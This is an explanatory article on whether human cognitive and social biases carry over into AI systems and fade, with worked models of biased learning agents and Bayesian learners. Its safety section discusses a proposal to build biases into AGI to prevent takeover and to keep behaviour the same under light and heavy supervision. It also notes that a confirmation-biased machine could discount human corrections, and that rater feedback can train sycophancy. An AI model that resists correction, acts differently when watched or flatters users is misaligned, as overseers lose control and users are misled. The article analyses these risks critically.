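# Do human biases carry over into AI systems, and do they fade?

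## What transfer and decay mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a human bias when its judgements or choices show a systematic error or prejudice that people have. Engineers write some of these biases into programs on purpose, and machines pick up others from the text, records and ratings that people supply. The two main research questions are whether a machine with a human bias behaves as the biased human would, and whether the bias then weakens, persists or grows. Both matter because people often give tasks to machines hoping to avoid human failings. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot fall asleep at the wheel. A bias carried over from the car's makers would partly defeat that hope, though it would matter less if it faded by itself.

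Most of the research concerns learning agents and language models. A learning agent is a program that takes actions and adjusts its later choices based on the results. A simple example is a program that tries several slot machines and gradually chooses the one that pays best more often. A language model is a program that produces text. Its training starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of writing. Developers then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on people's ratings of its answers.

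### Three meanings of bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning or choice. In anchoring, for example, people who have just seen a high number tend to guess high when they estimate a quantity, even if the number is irrelevant. Someone whose guesses scatter widely around the truth is inaccurate, but has no bias of this kind unless the guesses lean one way.

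Social bias is a systematic difference in how people judge or treat members of different groups, without a relevant reason. For example, a college is biased if it prefers one of two equally qualified applicants because of race or gender. The philosopher Thomas Kelly connects such cases with the demand to treat like cases alike, according to a review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Kelly also offers a much wider definition, on which a bias is any systematic departure from a norm. The reviewer tests this definition on a basketball referee who always mistakes one type of foul for another, equally often against both teams. The referee is biased by Kelly's definition, but the reviewer thinks the referee is merely incompetent. The example separates the cognitive meaning of bias from the social one, because the error is systematic but neither team is treated worse than the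 other.

Statisticians use the word without any blame. For them, bias is the gap between the true value and the average result that a method would give over many repetitions. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, imagines a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a bulletin board. Tall people sign up more readily, so a study of height that recruited this way would tend to overshoot every time. A fairly drawn sample that happens to come out tall is just bad luck. Scatter of that sort goes by the name of variance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains how the two combine when squared error is the measure:

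mean squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part of the error that no method could remove. A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. A bathroom scale that always reads one kilogram heavy has a mean squared error of 1, while a scale that is right on average but has a standard deviation of three kilograms has a mean squared error of 9.

### The dispute over the standard

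All three meanings assume a standard to deviate from. Danks and London define bias as such a deviation, and add that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car that learns only from the streets of Pittsburgh. Its driving may match Pittsburgh traffic exactly and still deviate from traffic in the United States as a whole, so whether the car is biased depends on where its makers intend it to drive.

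The usual standards for cognitive biases are logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the heuristics-and-biases school, gave people problems that have a correct answer under these rules. In one, 85 percent of a city's taxis are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness to a night-time hit-and-run identifies the taxi as Blue, and tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80 percent of the time. When asked how likely it is that the taxi was Blue, people most often say 80 percent. But if the witness saw 100 of the city's taxis, they would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. Only 12 of those 29 reports, or about 41 percent, would be right. People appear to overlook how rare Blue taxis are, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

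The bounded-rationality school starts from Herbert Simon's observation that people have limited time, knowledge and computing power, so they settle for an option that is good enough. Its most prominent member, Gerd Gigerenzer, argues that heuristics (rules of thumb) work well in the environments that suit them. He also criticizes the norms the other school uses to judge people's reasoning. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, discusses the Linda problem, in which participants read a description suggesting that a woman named Linda is a feminist. They then say whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman count this as a fallacy, because two things can never be more probable together than one of them is alone. Gigerenzer replies that "probable"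 in ordinary English can mean "plausible", and that many readers take "bank teller" on its own to imply that Linda is not a feminist. Some statisticians also refuse to apply probability to single events.

Some evidence supports Gigerenzer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which asking people which alternative was more frequent, instead of more probable, cut the share who made the error from 77 to 27 percent. Kahneman and Tversky answered that judgements of frequency also show large and systematic biases. Gigerenzer does not deny this, but objects that their theory cannot predict when the errors will appear.

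Researchers can test machines for human biases without settling whether people are foolish to have them. *CogBias* (2026), a study of language models, notes that both camps accept that heuristics produce systematic deviations from the norm in the laboratory. A researcher can therefore check whether a machine breaks the same rule as people, in the same direction. The dispute still matters for judging the result, because a machine that loses a shortcut may be worse off if the shortcut works well in the setting where the machine operates.

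*(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), points out that developers train language models to predict the next token, while users judge the output as they would judge human speech, for its truth and coherence. A model that reproduces a common fallacy may therefore predict text well, because people write down fallacies.

### How a bias gets in

The survey divides biased machines into those whose designers built in a human bias and those that acquired one by accident. A programmed bias is one that designers deliberately write into a system's rules, while a learned bias is one that the system acquires from data, labels or feedback. The main argument for building in a bias is that it can reduce the information and calculation a machine needs. To catch a ball by calculation, a robot would need the ball's velocity and angle, along with every path it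 might take. Ball players run while keeping their eyes on the ball, and a robot that copied them would need only the angle of its gaze. Designers may also want a machine whose decisions people find easier to follow, or a model of human thinking to experiment on, and a few have proposed human biases as a safety measure.

Both rules and data can carry biases, whether intended or accidental. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that the people who write a system's rules can put their own biases into them without meaning to. Data can also be slanted deliberately. Danks and London describe developers who train a healthcare system on figures that reflect a fairer distribution of care than the real one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

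Accidental biases can enter a system in several ways, most obviously through its training data. The data may cover only part of the world, such as the streets of Pittsburgh, or they may accurately record a prejudice. If the doctors in a collection of old novels are all men, a model that learns to continue those novels is likely to make the next doctor a man, even if the novels were transcribed without error.

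Labels are the answers that people attach to training examples, and they can be wrong even when the examples are complete. For instance, a developer who wants to predict crime might use convictions as the label. The records may include everyone a court has convicted, but as Stinson remarks, police and judges decide whom to stop, whom to suspect and whose testimony to believe. A system that matched these labels perfectly would have learnt to predict the decisions of police and courts rather than crime.

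During finetuning, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. Raters who prefer answers that match their own opinions will unintentionally train the model to be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users at the expense of the truth. This bias comes from what raters approve of, so a model can acquire it even if its training text was free of it.

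Researchers disagree about how much design choices contribute to bias. In 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented on a tool that had sharpened a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote. Stinson argues that this explanation is incomplete, and one of the examples uses invented data with no prejudiced person behind them. A standard method called k-means sorts data points into groups by placing a chosen number of centres so that the total distance from points to centres is as small as possible. In the example, the method places two centres in data that contain one large, spread-out group and one small group far away. Both centres land inside the large group because that reduces the total distance most, and the small group ends up far from both. The data describe both groups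 accurately, so the smaller group's disadvantage comes from the decision to minimise the total distance.

The k-means algorithm has a bias that people need not share, so not every machine bias is a human bias that carried over. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make a similar distinction for language models between irrationality that mimics the biases in human text and irrationality that emerges without human biases to copy, as when a system contradicts itself or invents facts.

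### Same, absent or reversed

Suppose people who see a high, irrelevant number give estimates 20 percent higher than people who see a low one. If a machine given the same task also gives higher estimates after seeing the high number, this is transfer, meaning that the machine shows a human bias in the same direction as people do. If its estimates do not change, the machine does not have the bias. If its estimates are lower after seeing the high number, this is reversal. A reversal is no closer to the standard than a transfer of equal size, because an irrelevant number should not move the estimate in either direction.

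Amplification means that a system's output is more biased than the people or the data it came from. If the machine's estimates rose by 40 percent, for example, its bias would be twice that of the people in the comparison. Whether a system amplifies bias can depend on which baseline is used. A system may exaggerate a slight bias in its data and still be less biased than the clerks whose work it takes over.

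Researchers commonly test a language model for a bias by asking it two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) uses controlled variations like these to look for eight cognitive biases. The method suits cognitive biases, which Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) describe in *Machine Psychometrics* as "structured deviations from idealized rationality", because an experimenter can provoke and measure a structured deviation. They also warn that a machine's bias may have quite different causes from the human bias it resembles. A match on one test is therefore weak evidence that there will be a match on the next, and a remedy that works on people, such as rewording a question in terms of frequencies, may not work on the machine.

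### Fading, and by what process

A bias decays when it shrinks over some process without anyone trying to reduce it. We have to name the process, because "over time" can mean several unrelated things.

Decay in a learning agent usually comes from more experience. The agent starts with a mistaken leaning, acts, sees the results and revises, and the leaning may shrink as evidence against it builds up. In a language model, decay can mean that finetuning on new material alters habits left over from pretraining. It can also mean that later versions show less bias, but this compares separate products, each with its own data and design, rather than tracking a change within one model. Longer reasoning is another possible route, and it requires no new training. The same model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps may expose a slip or may elaborate on a biased starting point.

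Self-modification is mostly theoretical. An agent that could rewrite its own program might delete or keep a bias, depending on which looked better under its current goals and beliefs, which the bias may already have shaped. Repeated use by people, by contrast, happens every day. People act on a system's output, their behaviour becomes the system's next batch of data, and a bias can pass through this loop many times.

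The same bias can shrink in one of these processes and grow in another, depending on whether the system receives evidence that would correct it. Take a music service that starts out overrating popular songs. If one listener rated a broad selection of popular and obscure songs, the service could learn that this listener preferred other music, and its initial bias would weaken. But in ordinary use, the service chooses what people hear. It recommends popular songs, which then collect more ratings, while obscure ones stay unheard and unrated. Stinson describes this loop in recommendation systems and a similar one in search engines, where pages at the top of the results get clicks that keep them there.

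Decay also differs from deliberate removal, in which someone identifies a bias and tries to reduce it. In the k-means example, researchers did this by changing the quantity that the method minimises, so that each group received its own centre. One round of training can involve both decay and removal. If developers finetune a language model to stop it repeating ethnic stereotypes, any drop in stereotyping is removal, while any incidental drop in anchoring is decay. Removal requires someone to notice the bias and choose a standard to correct it by, so of the two, only decay could reduce a bias that nobody has noticed.

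## Simple agents given a human bias on purpose

A few designers have proposed putting human biases into machines to make them safer. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. They worry that people would lose control of a machine much more capable than themselves, so they want to hold it at or below the level of an average person. Part of their plan limits the hardware. They advise against more than 10 gigabytes of storage, for example, because the machine could then keep a copy of Wikipedia. They also list 14 cognitive biases that designers could build in, with a line on the good each would do. Five of them are:

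| Bias | What it is in people | Claimed effect on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Underestimating how long a task will take | It could not successfully plan a takeover |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks | It would keep confirming that helping humans is useful |
| Conservatism | Revising beliefs too little when evidence arrives | It would keep its initial values and "not become evil" |
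| Mere-exposure effect | Liking things because they are familiar | It would have good intentions towards humans, having spent time around them |
| Spotlight effect | Overestimating how closely others are watching | It would behave the same under light and heavy supervision |

Trazzi and Yampolskiy did not test any of the 14 biases, and some of the effects are doubtful. For example, the planning fallacy makes people too optimistic about their plans, so it might both encourage a machine to attempt a takeover and cause the attempt to fail.

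They acknowledge that some of these biases can lead to irrational behaviour, and say that designers must add them cautiously. They concede four limits to the plan. It covers only an AGI that imitates the brain with neural networks, and it assumes that this approach will succeed first. It requires a machine that cannot improve its own hardware or software, which may be very hard to guarantee and may conflict with corrigibility (a machine's openness to correction by people). A machine this constrained may not be generally intelligent. Finally, nobody could extend the design to a safe machine that is far more intelligent than people.

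Psychologists and biologists have simulated confirmation bias in simple learning agents. They mostly wanted to understand people and animals, but their results also show how the bias affects an agent.

### A rule that favours its own choices

The agents in these simulations repeatedly choose between two options, like a gambler with two slot machines. For each option the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of what the option pays on average. After an outcome r, it updates the estimate:

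new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is what the agent received minus what it expected. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that surprise added to the estimate. If the estimate is 0.2, the outcome is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.28.

An unbiased agent uses the same learning rate for every outcome. To create a confirmation bias, a programmer gives the agent a larger learning rate for outcomes that favour its choice, which are wins on the option it chose and losses on the option it passed up. Losses on the chosen option and wins on the other get a smaller rate. With rates of 0.15 and 0.05, for instance, a win on the chosen option raises an estimate of zero to 0.15, while a loss lowers it only to −0.05.

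The rule comes from experiments with people. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, asked 40 people to make 192 choices each between pairs of symbols that won or lost them a point. Half saw only the result of their own choice, while the other half also saw the result the other symbol would have given. The researchers then looked for the learning rates that best reproduced each person's choices.

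In both groups, wins on the chosen symbol moved people's estimates more than losses did. But the group that saw both results learnt more from losses on the symbol they had passed up, so they weren't simply learning more from good news. The best model had just two learning rates, one for outcomes that confirmed the choice and a smaller one for outcomes that went against it. Palminteri and Maël Lebreton report in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (2022) that learning rates estimated in different settings and species generally show the same asymmetry.

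The bias hurt people's performance when the odds changed. For one pair of symbols, the better one won 83 percent of the time and the worse one 17 percent, until the odds swapped after 12 trials. People with a larger bias then picked the right symbol less often than people with a smaller one. The two groups did equally well with pairs whose odds stayed the same. When both symbols won half the time, the more biased people still developed a stronger preference for one of them.

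### What the rule does in the long run

An example with numbers calculated from the rule, not from an experiment, shows how the bias can both help and harm an agent. Suppose one option wins with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, so the true average values are 0.2 and −0.2. The agent sees both options' outcomes on every trial, and its learning rates are 0.15 for confirming outcomes and 0.05 for disconfirming ones.

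An estimate stops drifting when the average upward pull from wins equals the average downward pull from losses. For a chosen option that wins with chance p, this happens when:

0.15 × p × (1 − Q) = 0.05 × (1 − p) × (1 + Q)

If the agent has settled on the better option, p is 0.6 and Q is about 0.64. The two learning rates are swapped for the option it doesn't choose, so its estimate for that option is about −0.64. The agent ranks the options correctly but greatly overestimates the difference between them, at about 1.27 instead of 0.4.

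This exaggeration is useful because the agent's choices are partly random. These simulations use a standard formula called softmax:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The number β sets how strongly the agent responds to the difference between its estimates. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the option with the higher estimate. When β is 4, an unbiased agent with accurate estimates picks the better option 83 percent of the time, and the biased agent picks it 99 percent of the time. The biased agent therefore earns almost 0.2 points per trial, compared with 0.13 for the unbiased one.

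An unbiased agent could do just as well if its sensitivity were about 13, so the bias only makes up for noise in the agent's choices. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, where biased agents earned more than unbiased ones in simulations of single agents. They explain that a seemingly poor learning rule can maximise reward if an agent makes its decisions with limited precision. Brains may be unable to avoid such noise, but an engineer can often reduce it directly.

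If early luck leads the agent to settle on the worse option, the same calculation gives an estimate of 0.33 for that option and −0.33 for the better one. The agent therefore ranks them in the wrong order and chooses the worse one about 93 percent of the time.

At these learning rates, however, the mistake does not last. The estimates of 0.33 and −0.33 assume that the agent never tries the better option, but it does so on roughly one trial in 15. Any win on those trials counts at the larger rate, because the agent chose that option. On average, these trials pull the estimates back until the agent prefers the better option again.

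A stronger bias can make the mistake last. With learning rates of 0.18 and 0.02, an agent stuck on the worse option has estimates of about 0.71 and −0.71, and chooses wrongly more than 99 percent of the time. It tries the better option so rarely that the average update pulls it back towards its mistaken estimates. More trials do not correct the error unless the agent has a rare run of luck. Unlike a mistaken starting belief, which evidence can correct, this error comes from how the agent weighs the evidence. People's expectations may get stuck in a similar way. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) explains that if a misleading cue alters how painful something feels, and people also learn less from experiences that contradict the cue, their expectations may never become accurate.

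### Biased agents in groups

Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, studied biased agents that can watch one another. They simulated groups of 1 to 20 agents, all choosing between the same two options. After each trial, every agent saw the others' choices and outcomes and averaged this information into its own estimates. For example, an agent that had passed up an option treated another agent's loss on it as confirmation of its own choice.

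The simulations compared three types of agent. Agents with a confirmation bias had learning rates of 0.15 for confirming outcomes and 0.05 for disconfirming ones, unbiased agents used 0.1 for both, and agents with a disconfirmation bias used 0.05 and 0.15. All had a sensitivity of 4, a value based on earlier experiments with people. The options' chances of winning were 0.3 and 0.1 in a poor environment, 0.6 and 0.4 in a mixed one, and 0.9 and 0.7 in a rich one. The researchers ran each combination 500 times, with 100 trials per run.

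In most conditions, agents with a confirmation bias earned more than both unbiased agents and those with a disconfirmation bias. The exceptions were groups of fewer than four in the rich environment and single agents in the mixed one. Agents with a confirmation bias also did better in larger groups, while group size made no apparent difference to unbiased agents. Agents with a disconfirmation bias almost always did worse than unbiased ones.

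The long-run calculation helps explain the exceptions. A lone agent sees only the results of its own choices, so it never sees the losses that would lower its estimate of the other option. It overvalues whichever option it tries. The table applies the same arithmetic to a lone biased agent with rates of 0.15 and 0.05. An unbiased agent would pick the better option about 83 percent of the time in all three environments.

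| Environment | True values | Biased agent's long-run estimates | How often it picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.4 and −0.8 | 0.13 and −0.50 | 92% |
| Mixed | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.64 and 0.33 | 77% |
| Rich | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.93 and 0.75 | 67% |

In the poor environment, the bias widens the gap between the estimates for the two options, which makes the better one easier to pick. In the rich environment, it pushes both estimates up towards the maximum of 1, which brings them closer together. Bergerot and colleagues give the same explanation for why small groups have trouble in rich environments. In a larger group, some agent is more likely to try the worse option and lose, and the others then lower their estimates of it.

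A stronger bias needed a larger group to offset it. In runs of 200 trials in the rich environment, biased agents with rates of 0.15 and 0.05 overtook unbiased ones at a group size of two. With rates of 0.17 and 0.03 they needed a group of three, and with 0.18 and 0.02 they needed a group of between four and six.

Runs with the same settings could also end very differently, which the average results don't show. Bergerot and colleagues ran 1,000 longer simulations of 1,000 trials each and recorded how strongly one agent in the group preferred the better option at the end. Unbiased agents all ended with similar preferences. In pairs of strongly biased agents in the rich environment, some ended up very strongly preferring the better option, while others had little preference or preferred the worse one. On average, these agents picked the better option 69 percent of the time, compared with 85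 percent for unbiased agents in pairs. In groups of five, the averages were 87 percent with the strong bias, 95 percent with the mild one and 84 percent with none.

The researchers then gradually varied the strength of the bias, measured as the ratio of the two learning rates. In the mixed environment, some runs ended with the worse option ahead once the ratio passed 3. This fits the calculation that an agent with rates of 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of 3, recovers from a bad start. In the poor environment, the runs did not split at any ratio they tried, up to 5. The best ratio in the mixed and rich environments was between 2 and 3.

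Pairs of agents that split in this way usually ended up disagreeing, with one doing well and the other badly. Most groups of five reached agreement. The disagreement also disappeared when the researchers lowered the agents' sensitivity enough, because agents that choose more randomly keep testing the option they like less. But small groups of these more exploratory agents still did worse than unbiased ones in the rich environment.

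All these results come from agents that face fixed odds and can see everything their peers do. Bergerot and colleagues suspect that the bias would hurt agents in a changing environment, because it makes them slower to abandon a favourite option.

### Whether selection keeps the bias

If the bias often improves performance, selecting agents for performance might preserve it. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, tested this with simulated evolution. They gave each of 1,000 agents its own settings, including separate learning rates for results that were better and worse than expected, and had each make 160 choices. They then removed the 50 least accurate agents, duplicated the 50 most accurate, and repeated this for 200 generations. The agents saw only the results of their own choices, so the bias took its simpler form, in which an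 agent learns more from wins than from losses.

Evolution usually favoured the bias. The researchers ran the whole process 100 times in each of seven environments with stable odds. In six of them, the surviving agents learnt more from wins in every run. In one of these environments they also started some populations with equal learning rates, and the bias emerged every time. But in the richest environment, where the options won 95 and 45 percent of the time, 64 percent of runs ended with agents that learnt more from losses. The researchers explain that it generally helps to learn more from rare outcomes, and losses are rare in a rich environment.

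Frequent change also reversed the bias. When the better and worse options swapped places once during the 160 trials, the bias still emerged in 84 to 100 percent of runs, depending on how the researchers timed the swap. With seven swaps, the range was 52 to 96 percent. With 31 swaps, or about one every five trials, agents learnt more from losses than from gains in every run. When the options swap this frequently, a loss often means the odds have just changed, so an agent that gives losses less weight will be slow to switch.

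The agents in these experiments keep track of two numbers, whereas most modern learning systems are deep neural networks, which compute their estimates from many adjustable connections. Hoxha and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained on many two-option tasks developed the same bias without anyone programming it in. That training covered tasks with stable odds, and the agents that Hoxha and colleagues evolved also tended to acquire the bias on such tasks.

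Shen and Feng (2024), in *CM-DQN*, programmed the bias into a deep network that learns to land a simulated spacecraft. They reasoned that changing the learning rate affects each update less directly in a deep network than in a slot-machine task. So after a bad surprise, their program made the usual correction, then partly undid it with a step a tenth as large in the opposite direction. The biased network scored higher at landing than an unbiased network and one with the opposite bias. But they used only one random seed, meaning one set of chance events during training, and they acknowledge that some of the difference may be luck. The result is therefore weak evidence that the advantage carries over to larger systems.

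None of these agents could choose where to look for evidence, but people also show confirmation bias in that choice, for instance when they read newspapers that share their views. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that this can be the best strategy. In their model, an agent must decide between two hypotheses and can pick sources that lean towards either. To minimise its chance of error, it should use a neutral source when undecided, and sources that lean further towards its favoured hypothesis as its confidence grows.

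This makes sense in the model because a source fully aligned with a hypothesis always answers yes when the hypothesis is true, so a single no would refute it. The agent also takes every answer at face value, without discounting unwelcome ones as the slot-machine agents do. The argument relies on mathematics from quantum theory, in which the answers from different sources need not have a joint probability distribution, so it may not apply to ordinary evidence.

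### Whether people really have this bias

Programmers built the bias into these simulated agents, but it is less certain that people have it. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, argues that an unbiased learner can appear to have the same bias when researchers analyse its choices in the usual way.

Godara's example is a Bayesian learner, which starts with a range of possibilities and revises their probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose it initially treats every possible chance of winning as equally likely. After seeing t outcomes from an option, w of them wins, its estimate of the chance of winning is (w + 1)/(t + 2). Rewriting this as an update rule gives a learning rate of:

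α = 1/(t + 3)

The learner has no bias because its learning rate is the same for wins and losses. That rate falls with experience. The first outcome moves the estimate by 1/3 of the surprise, and the 24th moves it by 1/26.

Palminteri and colleagues used a model with constant learning rates. When Godara fitted that kind of model to choices made by simulated Bayesian learners, the fitted model showed a confirmation bias that the learners did not have. This happens because Bayesian learners switch between options less as their estimates settle. An unbiased model with a constant learning rate keeps reacting to each new outcome, so it predicts too much switching. Giving more weight to confirming outcomes reduces the predicted switching, so it can improve the fit.

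Godara then reanalysed the 2017 data from people who had seen both outcomes. The biased model matched their choices more closely, but it also had more adjustable settings, which makes a close match easier. After a standard penalty for those extra settings, the Bayesian model described most participants best. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, because the result depends on how researchers penalise complexity. People may combine a falling learning rate with a smaller bias than the original analysis suggested.

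Godara proposes telling the two explanations apart by adding a third option at the end of the experiment. Suppose the original options both win half the time. A Bayesian learner's estimates will approach 50 percent for each, while a learner with learning rates of 0.15 and 0.05 will come to value its favourite as if it won 75 percent of the time. The experimenter separately teaches participants about a new option that wins, say, 65 percent of the time, then offers it against the old favourite. The Bayesian learner should choose the new option, while the biased learner should stay with the favourite.

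For the test to work, participants need to learn the new option's value accurately, but the bias might inflate their estimate of it too. Having a computer make the choices during the teaching stage might prevent this. Bergerot and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed no confirmation bias when they had to follow a computer's choices.

The objection also affects the claim that the bias is useful. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz compared biased agents with unbiased ones whose learning rates stayed constant, as did Bergerot and colleagues. Godara suggests that this helps explain why the biased agents did better. The evolved agents had constant learning rates too, so selection could not have produced a learner whose rate falls over time. When the odds are stable, a falling rate might keep the learner just as steady without distorting its estimates. It would be less suitable when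 the odds change, because an experienced learner would barely respond to new results.

### What this means for the proposed safety measure

Trazzi and Yampolskiy hoped that confirmation bias would lead a machine to keep confirming that it is useful to help humans. In the simulations, the rule strengthens whatever choice the agent has already made, good or bad. It would therefore protect a commitment to helping people only if the machine already had one, and would equally protect a harmful aim.

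In *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, Lefebvre, Deroy and Bahrami (2024) simulated 10,000 agents that never interacted. Each day for 90 days, every agent stated which of two options it favoured and then received a random piece of good or bad news about each. With a moderate or strong confirmation bias, the population split into opposing camps, even though the options were equally good. When agents were given different starting preferences, most kept and strengthened them. The strength of the bias affected how extreme an agent became, but not which side it took.

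The researchers then made one option clearly better by ensuring it received no more bad news. The population as a whole moved towards it, but some agents still favoured the other option 90 days later. This is a problem for using this bias as a safety measure. People may need to correct a machine that started out with the wrong aim, and a machine with this bias would give their objections less weight because they count as disconfirming evidence.

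The effect of conservatism, another bias on the list, also depends on the starting point, because a machine that keeps its initial values is safe only if those values were good.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also wanted the biases to limit what the machine could do. But confirmation bias often made the simulated agents better at their task, especially when their choices were noisy and the odds were stable. A designer couldn't predict whether the bias would weaken or strengthen a machine without knowing how often the machine will succeed, how quickly its surroundings will change and whether it can learn from others' mistakes.

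## When experience corrects a built-in bias

The agents with unequal learning rates could stay wrong because of how they weighed evidence. Probability theory also describes learners that weigh evidence correctly but start from a mistaken belief. Experience often corrects such learners, and mathematicians have worked out when it does.

### A mistaken starting point

Suppose a learner expects a coin to land heads 80 percent of the time, although the coin is fair. Statisticians call a learner's starting probabilities its prior. This learner holds its prior as firmly as if it had already seen 10 tosses, 8 of them heads and 2 tails. After n real tosses, h of them heads, its estimate of the chance of heads is:

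(8 + h) / (10 + n)

About half of the real tosses come up heads, so the expected estimate is 0.65 after 10 tosses, 0.527 after 100 and 0.503 after 1,000. The 10 imaginary tosses still count, but the real ones come to outnumber them. Statisticians describe this as the prior washing out. A learner whose prior had the weight of 1,000 tosses would need 1,000 real ones, rather than 10, to bring its expected estimate down to 0.65.

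Data can correct a biased prior only if the prior gives some probability to the truth, or at least to hypotheses arbitrarily close to it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the data.

The data must also distinguish between the hypotheses. The philosopher Gordon Belot imagines someone who watches endless tosses of a coin to learn whether it favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will settle which side the coin favours but carry no information about its denomination, so a learner who starts out convinced that it is a dime will still be convinced after a million tosses.

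### When the truth is missing from the hypotheses

A learner has a misspecified model if its set of hypotheses leaves out the truth. For example, it might be certain that a fair coin favours heads, and consider only chances of 0.6 or more. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where the beliefs of such a learner end up. The answer depends on a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

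K(θ) = average of ln( p(y) / q_θ(y) )

Here p(y) is the true probability of an observation y, q_θ(y) is its probability under hypothesis θ, and the average is over the observations the world produces. The divergence is zero when a hypothesis gets every probability right and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair, the divergence is 0.020 for the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.6, and 0.223 for the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.8.

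Berk's result is that, as data accumulate, the learner's beliefs become confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence:

beliefs settle within { θ : K(θ) is as small as possible }

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a modern version that covers much larger sets of hypotheses. It again requires enough prior weight near the closest hypothesis and a way to distinguish that hypothesis from the others using the data.

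The learner that considers only chances of 0.6 or more will settle on 0.6. If its initial estimate was 0.8, experience can reduce the error from 0.3 to 0.1 but no further, even as the learner grows more confident. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the data favour 0.6 over 0.8 by 1.5⁵⁰ to one, or about 640 million to one.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why this happens. Take a learner with only two hypotheses, and let r be its initial odds for hypothesis 2 against hypothesis 1. After t observations, the probability it gives to hypothesis 1 is roughly:

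1 / (1 + r × e^(−t(K₂ − K₁)))

If hypothesis 1 is closer to the truth, K₂ − K₁ is positive, so the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1. The prior appears only in r, which the exponential term soon outweighs. The prior's influence therefore fades even when both hypotheses are false, and the error that remains comes from hypotheses the learner never considered.

Two false hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) illustrates this with a fair coin and a learner who considers two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.45 or that it is 0.55. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.55 by 11/9, and each tail divides them by 11/9. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is ordinary, and it would leave the learner with odds of about 500 million to one in favour of one hypothesis.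 Later tosses can reverse those odds. Berk had likewise found that beliefs need not converge when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth.

### Actions and beliefs that support each other

Berk's theorem covers learners who only observe, but most agents also act, and their actions affect what they see next. Esponda and Pouzo extended the theory to such agents, using an example that Tversky and Kahneman made famous.

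An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. A student who did unusually badly will tend to do better next time, and one who did unusually well will tend to do worse, because unusual results are rare. The instructor's model omits this effect, called regression to the mean, so the instructor attributes any change to the feedback.

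An instructor who praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one will see criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and praised students decline by as much. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise harms, and starts to criticise some good performances too. Discomfort at criticising good work eventually stops this shift. Suppose the discomfort is as bad for the instructor as a 1.8-point drop in a student's performance for every point by which the criticised performance beat the average, where a point is one standard deviation. By Esponda and Pouzo's formula, the instructor will end up criticising everyone who scores less than one point above average, or 84 percent of students, and believing that criticism adds 0.29 points and praise takes away 1.53. Both estimates match the changes the instructor sees, but the true effects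 are zero.

Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It has two requirements:

- The agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs.
- Its beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses closest to the truth, where closeness depends on the data that those actions produce.

In the ordinary Nash equilibrium of game theory, the second requirement is instead that beliefs are correct. Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite problem that meets some technical conditions has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

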